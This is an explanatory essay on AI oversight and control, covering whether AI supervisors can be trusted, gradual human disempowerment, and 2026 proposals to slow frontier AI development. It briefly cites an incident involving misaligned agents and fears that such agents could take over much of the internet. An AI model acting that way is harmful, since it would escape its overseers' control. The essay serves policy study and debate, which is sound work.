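It is hard to know whether AI supervisors can be trusted. A company can easily tell whether a new method makes a model faster, but it is harder to tell whether the model would behave well in situations that no test covers. AI supervisors might share the faults of the systems they supervise, especially if both are copies of the same model. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. Supervisors from a different developer would help, as would older models that people have studied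 for longer, though an older model may not understand what a much stronger one is doing.

The chance of failure depends on how hard it is to build safe systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but complains that Amodei asserts the same about future ones without arguing for it. The criticism is fair, because success with systems that people can still check is limited evidence about systems they can't. Yudkowsky and Soares leave a similar gap when they infer near-certain disaster from difficulties that researchers have only begun to study.

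### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if no AI system rebels. The argument resembles Binder's point about governments that no longer need taxpayers and soldiers, but also covers firms, which now need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and each change makes the next easier. For example, firms that earn more from automation can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour it.

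People may be able to switch off an AI system but find the consequences too damaging to do so. If a bank's AI decides who gets a loan, the directors can switch it off whenever they like, but they would lose customers to rival banks that kept theirs. The financial regulator could order every bank to stop using AI, but it relies on AI to understand the banks, and the government relies on the banks' taxes.

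Whether people in this example have lost control depends on what it means to be "able" to correct a system. They still have technical control of every machine, but may not have control in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way to restore it. This could happen while people remain alive and prosperous. They add that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the system.

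The practical sense seems better. If a city's water system would fail within a day of its AI being turned off, the off switch gives the city little control. A drill in which engineers ran the system by hand for a week would test that control better than inspecting the switch.

One objection is that people have solved problems of this kind before. No factory could afford to give up child labour while its competitors kept it, but a law could stop all of them at once. The same remedy would work for AI as long as legislators still needed voters. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. Many governments that live on oil revenue have little need of taxpayers and give citizens little say, which is some evidence for this view. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained thoroughly democratic, which suggests that strong institutions can survive after a government stops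 depending on taxpayers, if those institutions exist beforehand.

Gradual disempowerment does not require hostile goals, secret plans or superhuman weapons, so refuting the takeover argument would not rule it out. It would normally take decades, during which people could notice and object, but an intelligence explosion would give them much less time.

### Slowing AI to keep control

Chan and colleagues put information first among their proposals, because companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside sees them. Current reporting rules either cover this internal use poorly or don't say what companies must measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how much research AI performs, how fast their algorithms improve, how they split spending between staff and computing power, and any incidents with internal systems. Independent evaluators could test a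 system before a company uses it for research, or work inside the company as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors do.

To control the pace, the paper proposes limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period and running some automated research only on networks with no outside connection. It also recommends that governments write emergency plans and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, because they could not invent procedures while one was under way. The people from OpenAI and Anthropic who helped write the paper did so in a personal capacity, as Stan reports, so it does not bind either company.

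Support for slowing down grew inside the AI industry during 2026. In July, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to "pace" development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option to slow down later, rather than a pause.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an immediate slowdown in AI progress, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the July incident showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that such a group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed independent evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. In 2023 he had seen little use for a slowdown because models were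 too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but he thinks an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk.

One objection to slowing AI development is that it would cause harm. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt people who have never worked in the industry. It would also delay medical advances, and some patients who might have lived would die. These harms are a good reason to keep any slowdown short and to exempt useful applications of existing models, but a weaker reason to reject a slowdown altogether, because a disaster would cause harm too.

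Verifying a slowdown is harder. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), two senior figures at Anthropic wrote in June that companies would need to be able to confirm that rivals had slowed down, so that nobody could use the agreement to get ahead in secret. Evaluators inside a company can check its research, but they can't check a government project that refuses to admit them. Inspectors could count chips in known data centres, but the count wouldn't show whether the chips were serving customers or training the next model.

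Competition between countries makes agreement harder still. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei's position gives Beijing some reason for suspicion. He wants to cooperate with China on safety but, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips. Those restrictions might give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely, but they also give China less reason to slow down with them.

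Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who is making the proposal. He asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. A leading company might well favor rules that preserve the current ranking. This is an argument for letting governments set the pace, a position Amodei also came to support.

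On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Companies would assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, submit to outside tests and admit permanent evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the other two. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company would not be allowed to use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

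The waiting period lengthens what Ord calls the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop. If training a model takes three months, a 90-day wait doubles the length of each trip and allows about two trips a year instead of four. But older models could keep working on the successor during the wait, and the wait does not limit how much each trip improves the AI. A company might also avoid the wait by making many improvements that were each too small to count as "much more capable". The limits on capability would have to deal with these problems, and Amodei has not proposed values for those limits.

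Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. The wait would lengthen a three-month trip by only about 15 per cent.

Another approach, suggested in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is for outside assessors to enforce a maximum level of risk, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk a month. A risk of 1 per cent a month would add up to about 11 per cent a year (1 − 0.99¹²), which few people would accept from any other industry. Nobody can yet measure such a risk well enough to tell 1 per cent from 0.1 or 10. Even according to the proposal, the scheme would need long preparation and might be hard to carry out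 competently.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than a slowdown, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. With a ban, no one would have to choose a safe speed, but legislators would still have to define what it covers, and inspectors would need the same access to companies and data centres as under a slowdown.
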